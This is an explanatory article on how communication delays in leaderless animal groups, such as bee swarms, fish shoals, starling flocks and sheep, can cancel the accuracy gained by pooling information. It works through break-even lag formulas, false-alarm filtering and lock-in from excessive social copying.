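# Communication delays in leaderless groups, and when they cancel the accuracy gained by coordination

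## Accuracy, delay and the break-even point

In a leaderless group, no member collects all the information or gives orders, and decisions arise from members' responses to one another. Ant colonies, honeybee swarms and fish schools are natural examples, and engineers design some teams of robots the same way. By combining what its members know, such a group can decide more accurately than they would alone. But information takes time to spread through the group, and if the surroundings change in the meantime, the group may act on a situation that has passed. Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić (2026), in *Division of labor enables efficient collective decision-making under uncertainty*, start from this trade-off between accuracy and delay. Rahmani, Peruani and Romanczuk (2020), in *Flocking in complex environments*, found a similar tension in a simulated flock between how well the members coordinated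 and how well the flock responded to cues around it.

How much delay a group can tolerate depends on how much accuracy it gains by combining information and on how fast its surroundings change. A short formula gives the maximum tolerable delay if the surroundings are simple enough.

### A honeybee swarm

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and as many as 10,000 bees cluster on a branch while a few hundred of them, the scouts, look for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds one flies back and performs a waggle dance, a repeated figure-eight run that shows the direction and distance of the site. Scouts dance longer for better sites, so those sites attract visitors faster. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in the *American Scientist* article *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, stress that no small set of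 bees leads or dominates the choice. The queen doesn't need to take part in the search either. In the experiments below, the swarms chose a site even though she was kept in a small cage throughout.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, incidentally timed a leaderless group's response to a change in its options. In August 1997, on a nearly treeless island off the coast of Maine, they offered a swarm two nest boxes, each 250 metres away. One held 40 litres and the other 15, a size bees accept but do not like. Through the morning the scouts favoured the large box, where observers saw up to nine at once, compared with one or two at the small box. At 12:30 the experimenters spoiled the large box by widening its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres. The number of scouts there immediately fell sharply while the number at the small box rose, and at 13:28 the swarm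 took off towards the small box. Two more swarms made the same switch the following year.

That is a delay of 58 minutes, and probably a favourable one, because the swarm had no decision to reverse. Swarms start preparing for flight once about 15 bees are visible together at a site. This swarm leaned strongly towards the large box but had only nine bees there.

### Where the time goes

The 58 minutes are a response lag, which is the total time from a change in the environment to the group's change of decision. Two of its components need separate names because a remedy for one may not shorten the other.

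Transmission delay is the time a piece of news takes to travel from the member who has it to the others. For the bees this is the flight home and the dance. Adoption delay is the time between the news being available to members and most of them acting on it. The bees spend it inspecting the site, gathering there in numbers and warming their flight muscles, and the warming alone usually takes an hour or more. (A response lag can also include a wait before any member notices the change at all.)

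Much of the adoption delay in a swarm comes from its quorum, the number or share of members who must favour an option before the group commits to it. Fifteen bees visible at a site correspond to roughly 150 visiting it, since scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested the quorum by putting five good boxes side by side at one spot in place of a single box. The scouts spread over the five, so no box filled up quickly. All four swarms took longer to leave, averaging 442 minutes compared with 196 with one box. News of the spot still reached the cluster by the same kind of dance over the same distance, so nearly all of the extra four hours must be adoption delay, and faster messages would have saved these swarms very little time.

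Social weight, the last of the basic terms, is how heavily a member counts others' messages or actions relative to its own observation. One can picture it as a number w between 0 and 1, with the member's judgement equal to w times what others report plus (1 − w) times what it observes. Scout bees give the dance a large weight when they decide where to look and almost none when they decide whether the site is good. A recruit inspects the hollow herself and dances for it only if she too approves. These inspections take time, but they keep one scout's mistake from spreading through the rest.

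### What pooling adds

Pooling means combining several members' information into one judgement. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that around 800 people at an English agricultural fair had estimated the weight of an ox. The median estimate, the middle one when ranked by size, was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, note that the average individual error was far greater. In their account, pooling does not require a ballot, because animals that vote by moving are also pooling.

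Suppose N members each estimate some quantity, with no shared bias and with independent errors of standard deviation σ, and the group averages their estimates. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the estimates has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has variance σ²/N and a typical error of σ/√N. Averaging 25 members' estimates therefore cuts the typical error to a fifth of one member's, and halving it again takes 100 members. Biologists call this effect in moving animal groups the "many wrongs" principle. *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools* gives decreased sensitivity to changing environments as a possible drawback.

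For a choice between two options the classic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, and the voters err independently, then a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, give the exact expression, a binomial sum. Write q for the accuracy of the majority. With 25 members who are each right with probability 0.7, at least 13 must be right, so

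q = Σ C(25, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(25 − k), summed over k = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.98.

A single member is right with probability 0.70, a majority of three with probability 0.78, a majority of five with 0.84, and a majority of 25 with 0.98. Accuracy rises fastest with the first few members. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that when the two possible states of the world are equally likely and all members are equally accurate, no other way of counting their votes is more accurate than majority rule.

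The discussion so far has left out time, but in practice more accurate decisions take longer. In Seeley, Visscher and Passino's computer model, a low quorum gave fast decisions that were often wrong, and a high quorum gave slow decisions that were more often right. A quorum of 15 to 20 visible bees gave a good balance, and real swarms use a similar number. This trade-off arises because a quorum pools individual judgments. As Masuda, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015) explain in *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, several individuals must separately find an option suitable before the group can adopt it.

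The same trade-off between speed and accuracy appears when members only pass opinions over a network. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders*, compared two rules for combining these opinions. Under one, each member adds up its neighbours' opinions, weighted by their confidence, and takes the total as its new confidence. Under the other, members average repeatedly until everyone holds the weighted mean of the whole population. The averaging rule was more accurate but took longer to reach consensus.

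According to Leonard and Levin (2022) in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, repeated local averaging can match a central unit that holds every measurement if the network connects everyone and members update often enough. Delay makes the second condition harder to meet.

### A world that switches

The environment in this model has two states, such as "the north site is better" and "the south site is better". At each time step it switches to the other state with probability ε, the switching probability, regardless of what happened before. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of environment, with a standard setting of ε = 0.1, so a state lasts ten steps on average. Real environments vary along a continuum, as they acknowledge, but two states are enough for old information to become wrong.

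How fast it goes bad follows from one step of algebra. Let s be the probability that the environment is now in the same state as at some earlier moment. After one more step it is in that state if it was there and stayed, or if it was in the other state and switched back. The new probability is therefore s(1 − ε) + (1 − s)ε. Subtracting 1/2 from this leaves (s − 1/2)(1 − 2ε). Each step, in other words, multiplies the advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε. The advantage starts at 1/2, since at the earlier moment the state was certainly the same as itself, and so after L steps

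s = 1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 2ε)^L.

Suppose the group acts only on votes that are L steps old. At the time, the majority was right with probability q. Its action is right today if the vote was right and the environment is in the same state, or if the vote was wrong and the environment has since moved to the state the group mistakenly chose. The sum of the two cases, qs + (1 − q)(1 − s), simplifies to

accuracy after L steps = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)(1 − 2ε)^L.

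For the 25 members above and ε = 0.1, accuracy falls from 0.98 with fresh votes to 0.89 when the votes are one step old, 0.81 at two steps, 0.75 at three and just under 0.70 at four. At ten steps it is 0.55, only slightly better than a coin toss.

### The break-even lag

A member deciding alone looks at the environment as it is now and is right with probability p, however slow the group is. Setting the group's accuracy equal to p and taking logarithms gives the break-even lag, the response lag at which the group is exactly as accurate as a member deciding alone:

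L* = ln[(p − 1/2)/(q − 1/2)] / ln(1 − 2ε).

Leonard and Levin propose measuring collective intelligence as the difference between what a group achieves and what its members achieve on their own. By that measure, a group's collective intelligence is positive when its lag is shorter than L* and negative when its lag is longer.

With p = 0.7 and N = 25, L* is just under 4 steps at ε = 0.1 and about 44 steps at ε = 0.01. The table also covers other levels of individual accuracy, again for a majority of 25.

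| Accuracy of one member, p | Accuracy of a fresh majority, q | L* at ε = 0.1 | L* at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 5.6 steps | 61 steps |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 3.9 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.8 | above 0.99 | 2.3 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.9 | above 0.99 | 1.0 step | 11 steps |

More accurate individuals have less reason to wait for the majority's report. At p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the break-even lag is one step. The majority of 25 such members is practically never wrong, so its report from one step ago misleads only if the environment has switched since. That happens one time in ten, as often as an individual's own current observation is wrong.

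Less accurate individuals gain more from pooling, but only up to a point. For a group of 25 at ε = 0.1, the break-even lag L* stays below about 6.2 steps even when members are barely better than chance. Adding more members raises it only slightly. With p = 0.7, L* is 3.9 steps for the group of 25 and 4.1 for an infinitely large group, which would never err on fresh votes. Past a few dozen members, whether pooling improves accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the lag and on how fast the world changes.

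When ε is small, L* is close to ln[(q − 1/2)/(p − 1/2)] divided by 2ε. For p = 0.7 and 25 members, that is 0.44/ε, or a little under half the average time between switches. If the swarm with the 58-minute lag had been a panel of 25 with p = 0.7 (borrowed figures, since nobody measured a single scout's accuracy in these terms), the lag would have cancelled its advantage only if the better site changed more often than about every two hours and ten minutes. Tree hollows change more slowly than that, so a swarm can take an hour to decide and still benefit from coordination, but a fish school that took an hour to react to a predator would gain nothing from its accuracy.

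### What the calculation assumes

This is an illustration, not a model of any particular group, and its numbers depend on its assumptions. It assumes that members' errors are independent; shared errors would lower q and bring the break-even point closer.

It also gives individuals no memory, which understates how accurate a lone member could be, especially when the world changes slowly. At ε = 0.01, a member could make 44 observations of its own while the group was still catching up. If it simply took the majority of its last five, it would be right about 82 percent of the time instead of 70, and the break-even lag would drop from 44 steps to about 20. The 44 steps are therefore best read as an upper estimate.

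The formula also assumes that the group acts only on its old votes (a social weight of 1) and ignores what members see now. A group that can ignore stale messages need not do worse than its individual members. Finally, the formula treats q and L as separate quantities, whereas in a swarm the same quorum raises both.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about how serious the lag is outside such calculations and what a group should do about it. Some think large leaderless groups respond faster than individuals do, and *Motion cues tune social influence in shoaling fish* lists a quicker response to threats among the benefits of pooling. Others think copying neighbours slows the response to change. In a model by Torney, Lorenzi and colleagues (2015), in *Social information use and the evolution of unresponsiveness in collective systems*, natural selection gives individuals too high a social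 weight and brings the group close to lock-in, a state in which it keeps an outdated decision although members observe evidence against it. Some researchers would therefore remove some communication links, so that each member hears from fewer others and new evidence has less agreement to overcome. Kim and colleagues favour a mix of followers, who wait for good prospects, and a few explorers, who keep sampling the environment even when the expected immediate return is negative. Others think the group should let a coordinator decide when time is short.

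## The view that large leaderless groups respond faster

The break-even lag compares a group with a lone member that has current information, which real animals rarely have. A fish feeding alone may take a long time to notice a predator, and until it does, it too acts on outdated information. Some biologists therefore think that larger groups respond faster. With more animals watching, one of them notices a threat sooner, and if the alarm then crosses the group faster than the threat does, the group's total response lag can be shorter than the time a lone animal needs to notice the threat.

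If a lone member acts on observations that are ℓ steps old, its accuracy falls to 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2ε)^ℓ, by the same argument as for the group. Setting this equal to the group's accuracy gives a break-even lag of L* + ℓ. With 25 members, p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, L* was 3.9 steps, so if a lone member needs ten steps to notice a change, the group can take almost 14 and still do as well.

### Many eyes

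Ward, Herbert-Read, Sumpter and Krause measured speed and accuracy in *Fast and accurate decisions through collective vigilance in fish shoals* (2011). They released mosquitofish, a small freshwater species, into a Y-shaped channel, alone or in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. They hung a 12-centimetre replica of a predator in midwater in one arm, chosen at random. Fish that noticed the replica avoided it, so a group that swam into that arm had probably not noticed it in time.

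Lone fish took the safe arm about 56 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Groups of eight or more took it almost 90 percent of the time, according to *Larger groups make better decisions* (2011), the University of Sydney's account of the experiment. Even pairs were more accurate than lone fish. Fish in the larger groups also typically decided in less than half the time a lone fish took.

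Majority voting cannot explain a gain this large. If sixteen fish were each right 56 percent of the time and the group followed the majority, with ties broken at random, the group would be right only 68 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a lone fish spots the predator with probability d and otherwise picks an arm at random. Then d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.56, so d = 0.12. If one sighting is enough to steer everyone, a group of N fish goes wrong only when no fish sees the predator and the random guess is also wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.88^N/2. This gives 82 percent for eight fish and 94 percent for sixteen, and the measured figure lies between the two. This rough calculation suggests that these shoals were passing on rare sightings rather than averaging weak opinions.

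The researchers also checked whether larger groups did better simply because they were more likely to contain an expert. They tested solitary fish repeatedly and found no lasting differences in skill. In bigger groups, however, each fish changed direction less often, which the researchers took as a sign that the fish had divided the watching between them. IGB's *Two decide faster and more clever than one* (2011), a release from the Berlin freshwater institute where Krause works, adds that passing on the information took hardly any time. It was still unknown how the fish do this, but Ward assumed that a fish behaves differently once it detects a threat and that the others notice the change.

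The time saved was smaller than the number of fish watching would suggest. If fish spent the whole decision time waiting for a sighting, eight independent watchers would cut it to an eighth. But they also had to swim to the fork, and extra watchers don't shorten that swim. The channel was also small, so news of a sighting had only a short distance to travel.

### Turns in starling flocks

Starlings gather over their roosts at dusk in flocks of hundreds that turn together. In *Information transfer and behavioural inertia in starling flocks* (2014), Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues measured how a turn spreads through such a flock. They filmed at a roost in central Rome with three high-speed cameras at 170 frames a second and reconstructed every bird's path in three dimensions. The data cover 12 flocks, each making one turn.

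A turning bird accelerates sideways, and a plot of that acceleration over time has a peak. For each pair of birds, the researchers found the time shift that best laid one bird's curve over the other's. From these delays they ranked the whole flock, from the first bird to turn to the last. The first few were always close together, so the turn started in one place. If r(t) birds have turned by time t and the flock has ρ birds per cubic metre, the news has filled a region whose radius is roughly

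x(t) = [r(t)/ρ]^(1/3).

The distance a turn had travelled through the flock, x(t), increased at a constant rate until the turn neared the flock's borders. Turns spread at 20 to 40 metres per second, while the birds themselves flew at 7 to 12. A turn could pass through 400 birds in just over half a second, and the last birds turned almost as sharply as the first. A falcon in a full dive can fly faster than a turn spreads, but the turn can still cross the flock before the falcon reaches it.

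The exact speeds are less certain than the straight line. An earlier version of the work, *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings* (Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues, 2013), reported speeds of 9 to 21 metres per second for 12 flocks of 50 to 595 birds. Even in that version, information needed only 25 to 100 milliseconds to travel between nearest neighbours, so it would cross a flock ten birds wide in a second at most.

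Most models of flocking predict something much slower. In them, each bird keeps turning its heading towards the average heading of its neighbours. Let φ be the angle between a bird's heading and the flock's, a the distance between neighbours and J the strength of the pull towards alignment. Then

∂φ/∂t = a²J ∇²φ,

where ∇²φ measures how far the neighbours' headings differ from the bird's own. This is the equation for diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads and pales in still water. The distance covered grows with the square root of time, so news takes four times as long to go twice as far. The signal also fades, because the many birds that have not turned pull the few that have back into line.

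Attanasi and colleagues added behavioural inertia, written χ, which is a bird's resistance to changing how sharply it turns. A starling cannot swing round in an instant. It has to bank first, and once it has banked it goes on turning. The neighbours' pull therefore changes the bird's rate of turning and not its heading directly:

χ ∂²φ/∂t² = a²J ∇²φ.

This equation describes a wave that travels at the constant speed a√(J/χ) without fading. If a few birds turn more sharply than the rest, the extra curvature passes to their neighbours, and then to those birds' neighbours, because it cannot die out where it arose.

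The theory also predicts that turns spread faster through better-aligned flocks. A flock's polarization Φ is 1 when all birds fly in the same direction and near 0 when their directions are random. The wave's speed, counted in bird spacings per second, should grow in proportion to 1/√(1 − Φ), so raising Φ from 0.84 to 0.96 should double it. Across the 12 flocks, this relation accounted for about three quarters of the variation in speed, which is good support, though from a small sample.

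Even in this theory, with some friction, the signal fades before it can cross a large enough flock, because the time it takes to decay depends on the birds and not on the size of the flock. *Collective response to local perturbations* (2023) describes the same model as ranging from efficient waves to damped diffusion, depending on the ratio of inertia to friction and on the size of the group. The Roman flocks were evidently small enough, or had little enough friction, for the signal to cross them before it faded.

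A starling signals a turn by turning, so transmission delay and adoption delay are the same here. Its neighbours turn in response without finding out why, which saves nearly all the time that scout bees spend on inspections. Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks*, deliberately studied turns with no predator or other visible cause, so there was often nothing to find out. These turns began near the tips of the flock's long axis, where birds stray from the common direction more often. The measurements establish how fast a turn spreads, but not whether a flock turns when it should.

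### The fastest group size

Detection gets quicker as a group grows, while crossing the group takes longer, so some size gives the shortest total. Suppose each of N animals detects a threat at a constant rate r, independently of the others. The chance that one animal has seen nothing by time t is e^(−rt), and the chance that none of them has is e^(−Nrt). The first detection therefore takes 1/(Nr) on average. If the animals stand in a flat square sheet with spacing s, the sheet is about s√N wide, and a wave of speed v crosses it in s√N/v. The response takes

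T = 1/(Nr) + s√N/v.

Adding one more animal changes T by −1/(rN²) + s/(2v√N). This is zero at

N = (2v/(rs))^(2/3).

If r is 0.02 per second (so a lone animal needs 50 seconds on average), the spacing is 1 metre and the wave speed is 20 metres per second, the fastest group has about 159 animals.

| Animals | First detection | Crossing the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 0 s | 50 s |
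| 10 | 5 s | 0.16 s | 5.2 s |
| 159 | 0.31 s | 0.63 s | 0.94 s |
| 1,000 | 0.05 s | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 10,000 | 0.005 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.001 s | 50 s | 50 s |

Past the best group size, the total response time rises slowly. A group of 10,000 still responds ten times as fast as one animal, and the advantage disappears only at about a million.

Almost all of this speed advantage depends on the news travelling as a wave. If the news still took a twentieth of a second to reach the first neighbour but then spread by diffusion, the crossing time would grow with the square of the distance, and so in proportion to the number of animals, N. The fastest group would have about 32 animals and take 3.2 seconds, and a group of 1,000 would be as slow as a lone animal.

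Assuming that all the animals watch independently overstates the advantage of large groups, because animals in the middle see mostly other animals. If only those on the four sides of the square keep watch, roughly 4√N of them, the best group size rises to 250 and the total time to 1.6 seconds, still far below 50 seconds. Reduced vigilance would slow detection more. If each animal's vigilance were inversely proportional to group size, N times r would stay constant and adding animals would not speed up detection. The mosquitofish did turn less in groups, but their accuracy still rose, so they cannot have reduced their vigilance that much.

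### False alarms

Critics can reasonably object that a group quick enough to spread every true alarm will also spread every false one, and the same arithmetic makes false alarms more frequent in larger groups. If each animal startles at nothing once an hour, a group of 159 has a false alarm about every 23 seconds. If each alarm spread through the group the way a turn spreads through a starling flock, the animals would have little time to feed and would waste energy fleeing.

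One remedy for false alarms is a small quorum. If animals flee only when three of them startle within a second, and the false startles are independent, false alarms drop from one every 23 seconds to about one every six or seven hours. When a real threat appears, the third animal detects it on average only 0.63 seconds after the first. The delay is this short because the group is large; a lone animal that waited for three sightings would have to make them all itself.

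The best test of this view so far is a field study published in 2025 by Pacher, Krause and colleagues. They watched sulphur mollies, small fish that live in a warm, sulphurous and oxygen-poor river in the Mexican state of Tabasco, in shoals of tens to hundreds of thousands. When a bird disturbs them, the fish dive together, and the dive spreads across the surface as a visible wave. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Smarter together*, the fish dive once after a harmless disturbance but repeatedly, sometimes for minutes, after an attack.

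The researchers compared attacks with harmless flybys in more than 200 events. They concentrated on the great kiskadee, whose attack looks much like a harmless pass because it strikes in flight and touches the water only with its beak. Larger shoals responded to more of the attacks, but their response to flybys stayed the same. The largest shoals detected close to 100 percent of kiskadee attacks, according to *Better together*, an account by Science of Intelligence, the Berlin research cluster behind the study.

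Larger shoals were also quicker. The researchers timed the interval between the first dive and the shoal's decision to keep diving, which excludes the time a fish took to notice the bird. The delay that shrank with size was therefore closer to adoption delay than to detection time, and the example above does not include this effect. The researchers did not assign the fish to shoals of different sizes, so another factor related to size may have contributed. Still, this is much better evidence on false alarms than the Y-maze, where one arm always held a predator.

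It is unclear how the shoals do this. An ordinary quorum seems unlikely, because a fish among 100,000 cannot watch all the others. Pacher suspects that the shoals are near criticality, a balance point at which information flows especially well through a large system. Near that point, a small disturbance can die out locally or spread to the whole shoal.

*Collective escape waves provide a generic defence against different avian predators*, a field study of fish waves, found that they also make birds wait longer before attacking. A shoal may therefore benefit from a wave even when the warning reaches fish that were in no danger. According to the same study, not every benefit of group size should be credited to coordination, since a crowd can confuse a predator without any social response among its members.

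Other fish limit false alarms by changing how they react to one another. *The case against efficiency*, a review of friction in social media that draws on animal groups, notes that nerve cells in many fish can trigger a startle before any higher processing. But false alarms rarely spread beyond a few fish, while true ones can recruit a whole school. Lab Manager's *Study Finds Fish Assess Misinformation to Avoid Overreaction* reports that coral reef fish readily flee when a neighbour does if they are alone or in small groups, but lower their sensitivity (their social weight, in this report's terms) when there is a lot of motion around them. The biologist Fahimipour described this to Nautilus as a way for animals to cope with too many signals at once.

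Some of the filtering happens before any fish reacts to another. *Reef fish escape responses selectively match predator attack speeds* (2026) found that reef fish fled from objects approaching at the speed of an attack and never from objects at cruising speed. This selectivity means fewer false startles to spread through the group, without slowing its response. Lower sensitivity to neighbours is a less perfect solution, because it presumably also makes it harder for a true alarm to spread through a busy crowd.

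In the fish tested so far, false alarms spread less easily than true ones. The findings on wild mollies suggest that large groups can respond faster without fleeing needlessly more often.

### Escaping is easier than changing course

More seriously, none of these experiments began with a group committed to the wrong choice. The mosquitofish entered the channel with no earlier decision to give up. The starlings abandoned a common direction within a second, but no bird had evidence that the old direction was better or worse than the new one. A flock can easily change direction if nothing depends on keeping the old one, but a bee swarm that has spent a morning gathering support for one hollow would probably find it harder to switch to another.

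Supporters can point again to the mollies, which start to dive after a harmless flyby and then stop. The shoal reverses its decision, but only moments after making it. *The effective collective* (Princeton University, 2013) comes closer to showing a lasting change. It reports that single fish and small groups lost their bearings in a complex, changing environment, but that the fish suddenly became highly responsive to their surroundings as group size increased. The larger groups kept up with repeated change, though that is still easier than abandoning an option that most members are actively supporting.

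In sheep, by contrast, the largest groups responded less reliably than smaller ones. Toulet, Gautrais and colleagues (2015), in *Imitation Combined with a Characteristic Stimulus Duration Results in Robust Collective Decision-Making*, trained ewes to walk to a yellow panel for corn when a collar vibrated. They put one trained ewe into a group of naive ewes in a 50-metre-square arena, let the group graze for 20 minutes and then switched on the collar. The others followed her in all 15 trials with groups of 8 and all 15 with groups of 16, but in only some of the 24 trials with groups of 32. In every trial, the naive sheep either all followed or all stayed.

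The researchers traced this to how each sheep responded to the others. It was more likely to set off when more sheep were moving and less likely when more were standing still. In a group of 32, the trained ewe sets off alone while the other 31 are still grazing, so the first follower takes longer to leave than in a smaller group. If no sheep has followed by the time the ewe reaches the panel and stops, the signal ends and the group stays where it is.

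The sheep differ from the fish and the starlings in two ways. A sheep walking off is a much weaker signal than a sudden dive, and the sheep that stay behind discourage others from leaving. In the worked example, uninformed animals merely wait for the information, and 1,000 of them add a second or two of delay, but in the sheep experiment they can stop it from spreading at all. The naive ewes had no evidence of their own that continuing to graze was a mistake, so this was not lock-in.

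## The view that copying neighbours slows the response to change

Lock-in can occur when a group's members give too much weight to what others are doing and too little to what they see for themselves. Researchers who worry about this think the harmful part of the response lag is adoption delay, the time members take to act on news they already have. In their view, news arrives soon enough, often through members' own senses, but the weight members give to their neighbours' behaviour stops them from acting on it, so faster messages would do little to help.

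### How much evidence it takes to disagree

In the model of Torney and colleagues, the environment alternates between two states, +1 and −1, at regular intervals. Each member has a personal estimate g of the true state G. The estimate drifts towards G at a rate λ while random noise of strength σ pushes it about:

dg = −λ(g − G) dt + σ dW,

where dW stands for the random pushes. If the environment stays as it is for a while, g scatters around G with a standard deviation of σ/√(2λ). With λ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the settings of one of their simulations, that is 2.24. A member relying on g alone would then be right about 67 percent of the time.

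Each member also sees what k others, drawn at random at every step, are currently choosing. It sees only their actions, and can't tell how confident they are or why they chose as they did. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining pieces of evidence, then gives the member's best choice. Its own estimate favours +1 over −1 by odds of e^(4λg/σ²). If it assumes that each neighbour is right with probability c, every neighbour choosing +1 multiplies those odds by c/(1 − c), and every neighbour choosing −1 divides them by the same amount. After taking logarithms, the member should choose +1 when

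4λg/σ² + (N₊ − N₋) ln[c/(1 − c)] > 0,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of neighbours choosing each option.

The assumed reliability c acts as the social weight. A member ignores its neighbours at c = 0.5 and always follows them at c = 1. Because c is an assumption, evolution can set it too high or too low. The rule also treats neighbours as independent sources of information, although some may be copying one another.

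Suppose the environment has switched to +1 and all eight of a member's neighbours are still choosing −1. If the member's confidence in its neighbours, c, is 0.55, it disagrees with them only when its own estimate is above 4.0, which happens about 9 percent of the time. If c is 0.6, the estimate has to be above 8.1, which happens less than 0.1 percent of the time, so disagreement is more than a hundred times rarer.

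In the simulations, accuracy at first rose with c. It peaked well above the accuracy a member would get by averaging k independent observations, because neighbours' choices also carry information from the neighbours' own neighbours. As c increased further, accuracy fell steeply to 0.5. By then the group was in lock-in, giving the same answer whatever the environment did, and it was right half the time only because the environment spent half its time in the state matching that answer.

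Groups close to this point responded late and then all at once. Once enough members have switched, the copying that held the group back makes the rest switch quickly. The delay in this model comes from getting a change started. This is compatible with the fast turns measured in starling flocks, because those measurements began when the first birds turned.

### Why selection overshoots

Torney and colleagues let c evolve to test whether natural selection would settle on the most accurate value. Members left offspring in proportion to their own accuracy, and the offspring inherited their parent's c with a small random change. The populations evolved past the most accurate value and stopped close to the point of collapse.

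The reason is easiest to see if one divides the time between two switches into two phases. For a response time T_R after a switch, most of the group is wrong. For the rest of the interval T, most of it is right. A member whose own weight is c′, in a group where everyone else uses c, has an average accuracy of

A(c′, c) = (T_R/T) · P(wrong phase, c′) + (1 − T_R/T) · P(right phase, c′),

where P is the member's chance of being right in each phase. Copying more helps the member in the right phase and hurts it in the wrong phase. Since the right phase is usually much longer, copying more pays. It also lengthens T_R for everybody, but a single member in a large group has almost no effect on T_R, so the longer delay doesn't enter into what is best for that member.

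Their equations for a large group can quantify this. Suppose each member watches 80 others, λ stays at 0.1 and σ at 1, and each state lasts 100 time units.

| Situation | Accuracy of the member or members in question |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses c = 0.504 | 94.3% |
| One member changes to c = 0.5057 while the rest stay at 0.504 | 96.7% |
| Everyone uses c = 0.5057 | 88.6% |
| One member goes back to c = 0.504 while the rest stay at 0.5057 | 88.2% |

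Each member does better by copying more, but when all of them do so, everyone ends up worse off, and no member gains by going back alone. The group's response time rises from about 3 time units to about 15, and becomes infinite just above c = 0.5059. Even these low values of c have a large effect, because 80 small influences add up. The break-even calculation took the lag as given, but here the lag depends on the social weight and has no upper limit.

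Selection keeps raising c until the group stays wrong for so long after each switch that neighbours become a noticeably worse guide. When mutations were larger, some simulated populations overshot and became completely unresponsive. Less social members then did better, and accuracy recovered. Members copy too much in this model even though gathering personal information takes no effort.

### Errors from noise and errors from delay

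Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026), in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, asked how far this collapse depends on what members tell one another. In their model, each member forms an estimate e of the environment at every step:

e = (o + ω Σ m) / (1 + kω).

Here o is the member's own observation (the true state plus noise), and Σ m is the sum of the messages its k neighbours sent one step earlier. The parameter ω is the weight of one message relative to that observation, so all the messages together have a social weight of w = kω/(1 + kω) on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. With ω = 0.5, w is 0.67 for a member with four neighbours and 0.8 for one with eight. The member chooses +1 if e is positive and −1 if it is negative.

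One study compared four kinds of message, mostly in random networks of 512 members who each had eight neighbours on average, while the environment switched every 250 steps.

| Kind of message | What a member takes in | What happens at high ω |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Each neighbour's raw observation | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Estimates | Each neighbour's current e | Accuracy declines gradually |
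| Quantized messages | Each neighbour's e, rounded to one of a few values such as +1 and −1 | Accuracy collapses |
| Limited attention | Neighbours' estimates, but only the few that are largest in absolute size | Accuracy collapses |

Kong and colleagues distinguished robustness error, meaning wrong decisions caused by noise in members' observations, from sensitivity error, meaning wrong decisions caused by a delayed or absent response to a change. As ω rose, robustness error fell and sensitivity error grew with all four kinds of message, so some intermediate weight was always best. With quantized messages or limited attention, sensitivity error rose sharply to 0.5, and the group did worse than members who ignored one another.

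This is the same trade-off between accuracy and delay, but it also depends on what group members exchange. Groups that exchange observations or estimates lose accuracy gradually if members give their neighbours too much weight, while groups that exchange yes-or-no messages can lose all of it within a narrow range of weights.

### Why the collapse is sudden

If members with a total social weight of 0.8 all hold an estimate of −1 when the environment switches to +1, exchanging estimates brings their average to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 after one step. Members then pass on −0.6, so the average becomes −0.28 at the second step, −0.02 at the third and +0.18 at the fourth. A higher social weight slows this change, but the average always turns positive eventually, because each step removes a fixed share of the remaining error.

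If members can send only +1 or −1, the average again moves to −0.6 after one step. But a member at −0.6 still sends −1, just as it did at −1, so the others can't tell that its opinion has weakened. The average therefore stays at −0.6 unless noise pushes enough members past zero at about the same time.

Limited attention has a similar effect for a different reason. Members who have begun to doubt the old answer have estimates near zero, so others ignore their messages. The strongest messages come mostly from members who still firmly support the majority, which makes the majority look more certain than it is. This happens only when members' estimates differ, since otherwise it wouldn't matter whose messages a member picked. Accordingly, the collapse appeared in the simulations only when observations were noisy enough.

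Below the critical weight, the group has one stable state, near the correct answer. Above it, a second stable state appears near the wrong answer. Lock-in occurs because, when the environment switches, a group that was right is now close to the wrong stable state and settles there. Just below the critical weight, this second state does not yet exist, but the group moves very slowly through the region where it is about to appear. This explains why the response time grows so steeply before the group stops responding.

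Lock-in goes together with hysteresis, which means that a group's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Suppose G could take any value and rose slowly from well below zero while everyone sent −1. Without noise, a member's estimate would be positive only when G exceeded kω. With ω = 0.5 and eight neighbours, the group would keep sending −1 until G reached +4. If G then fell slowly, the group would keep sending +1 until G reached −4. Between −4 and +4, the group's answer depends on where it started. Noise narrows this range, but as long as the range extends beyond −1 and +1, an environment that only switches between those two values can't change the group's answer.

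More detailed messages also narrow the range, which shrank when Kong and colleagues allowed three possible messages instead of two, and shrank further with five. Real animals may convey some of this extra detail, since others can judge something of how serious a threat is from how vigorously an animal flees. Lock-in still occurred when every member was connected to every other. It did not occur in networks where influence runs one way only, with no loops, because old opinions could not return to the members who had passed them on. But those networks were less accurate at their best, since members averaged out less of the noise.

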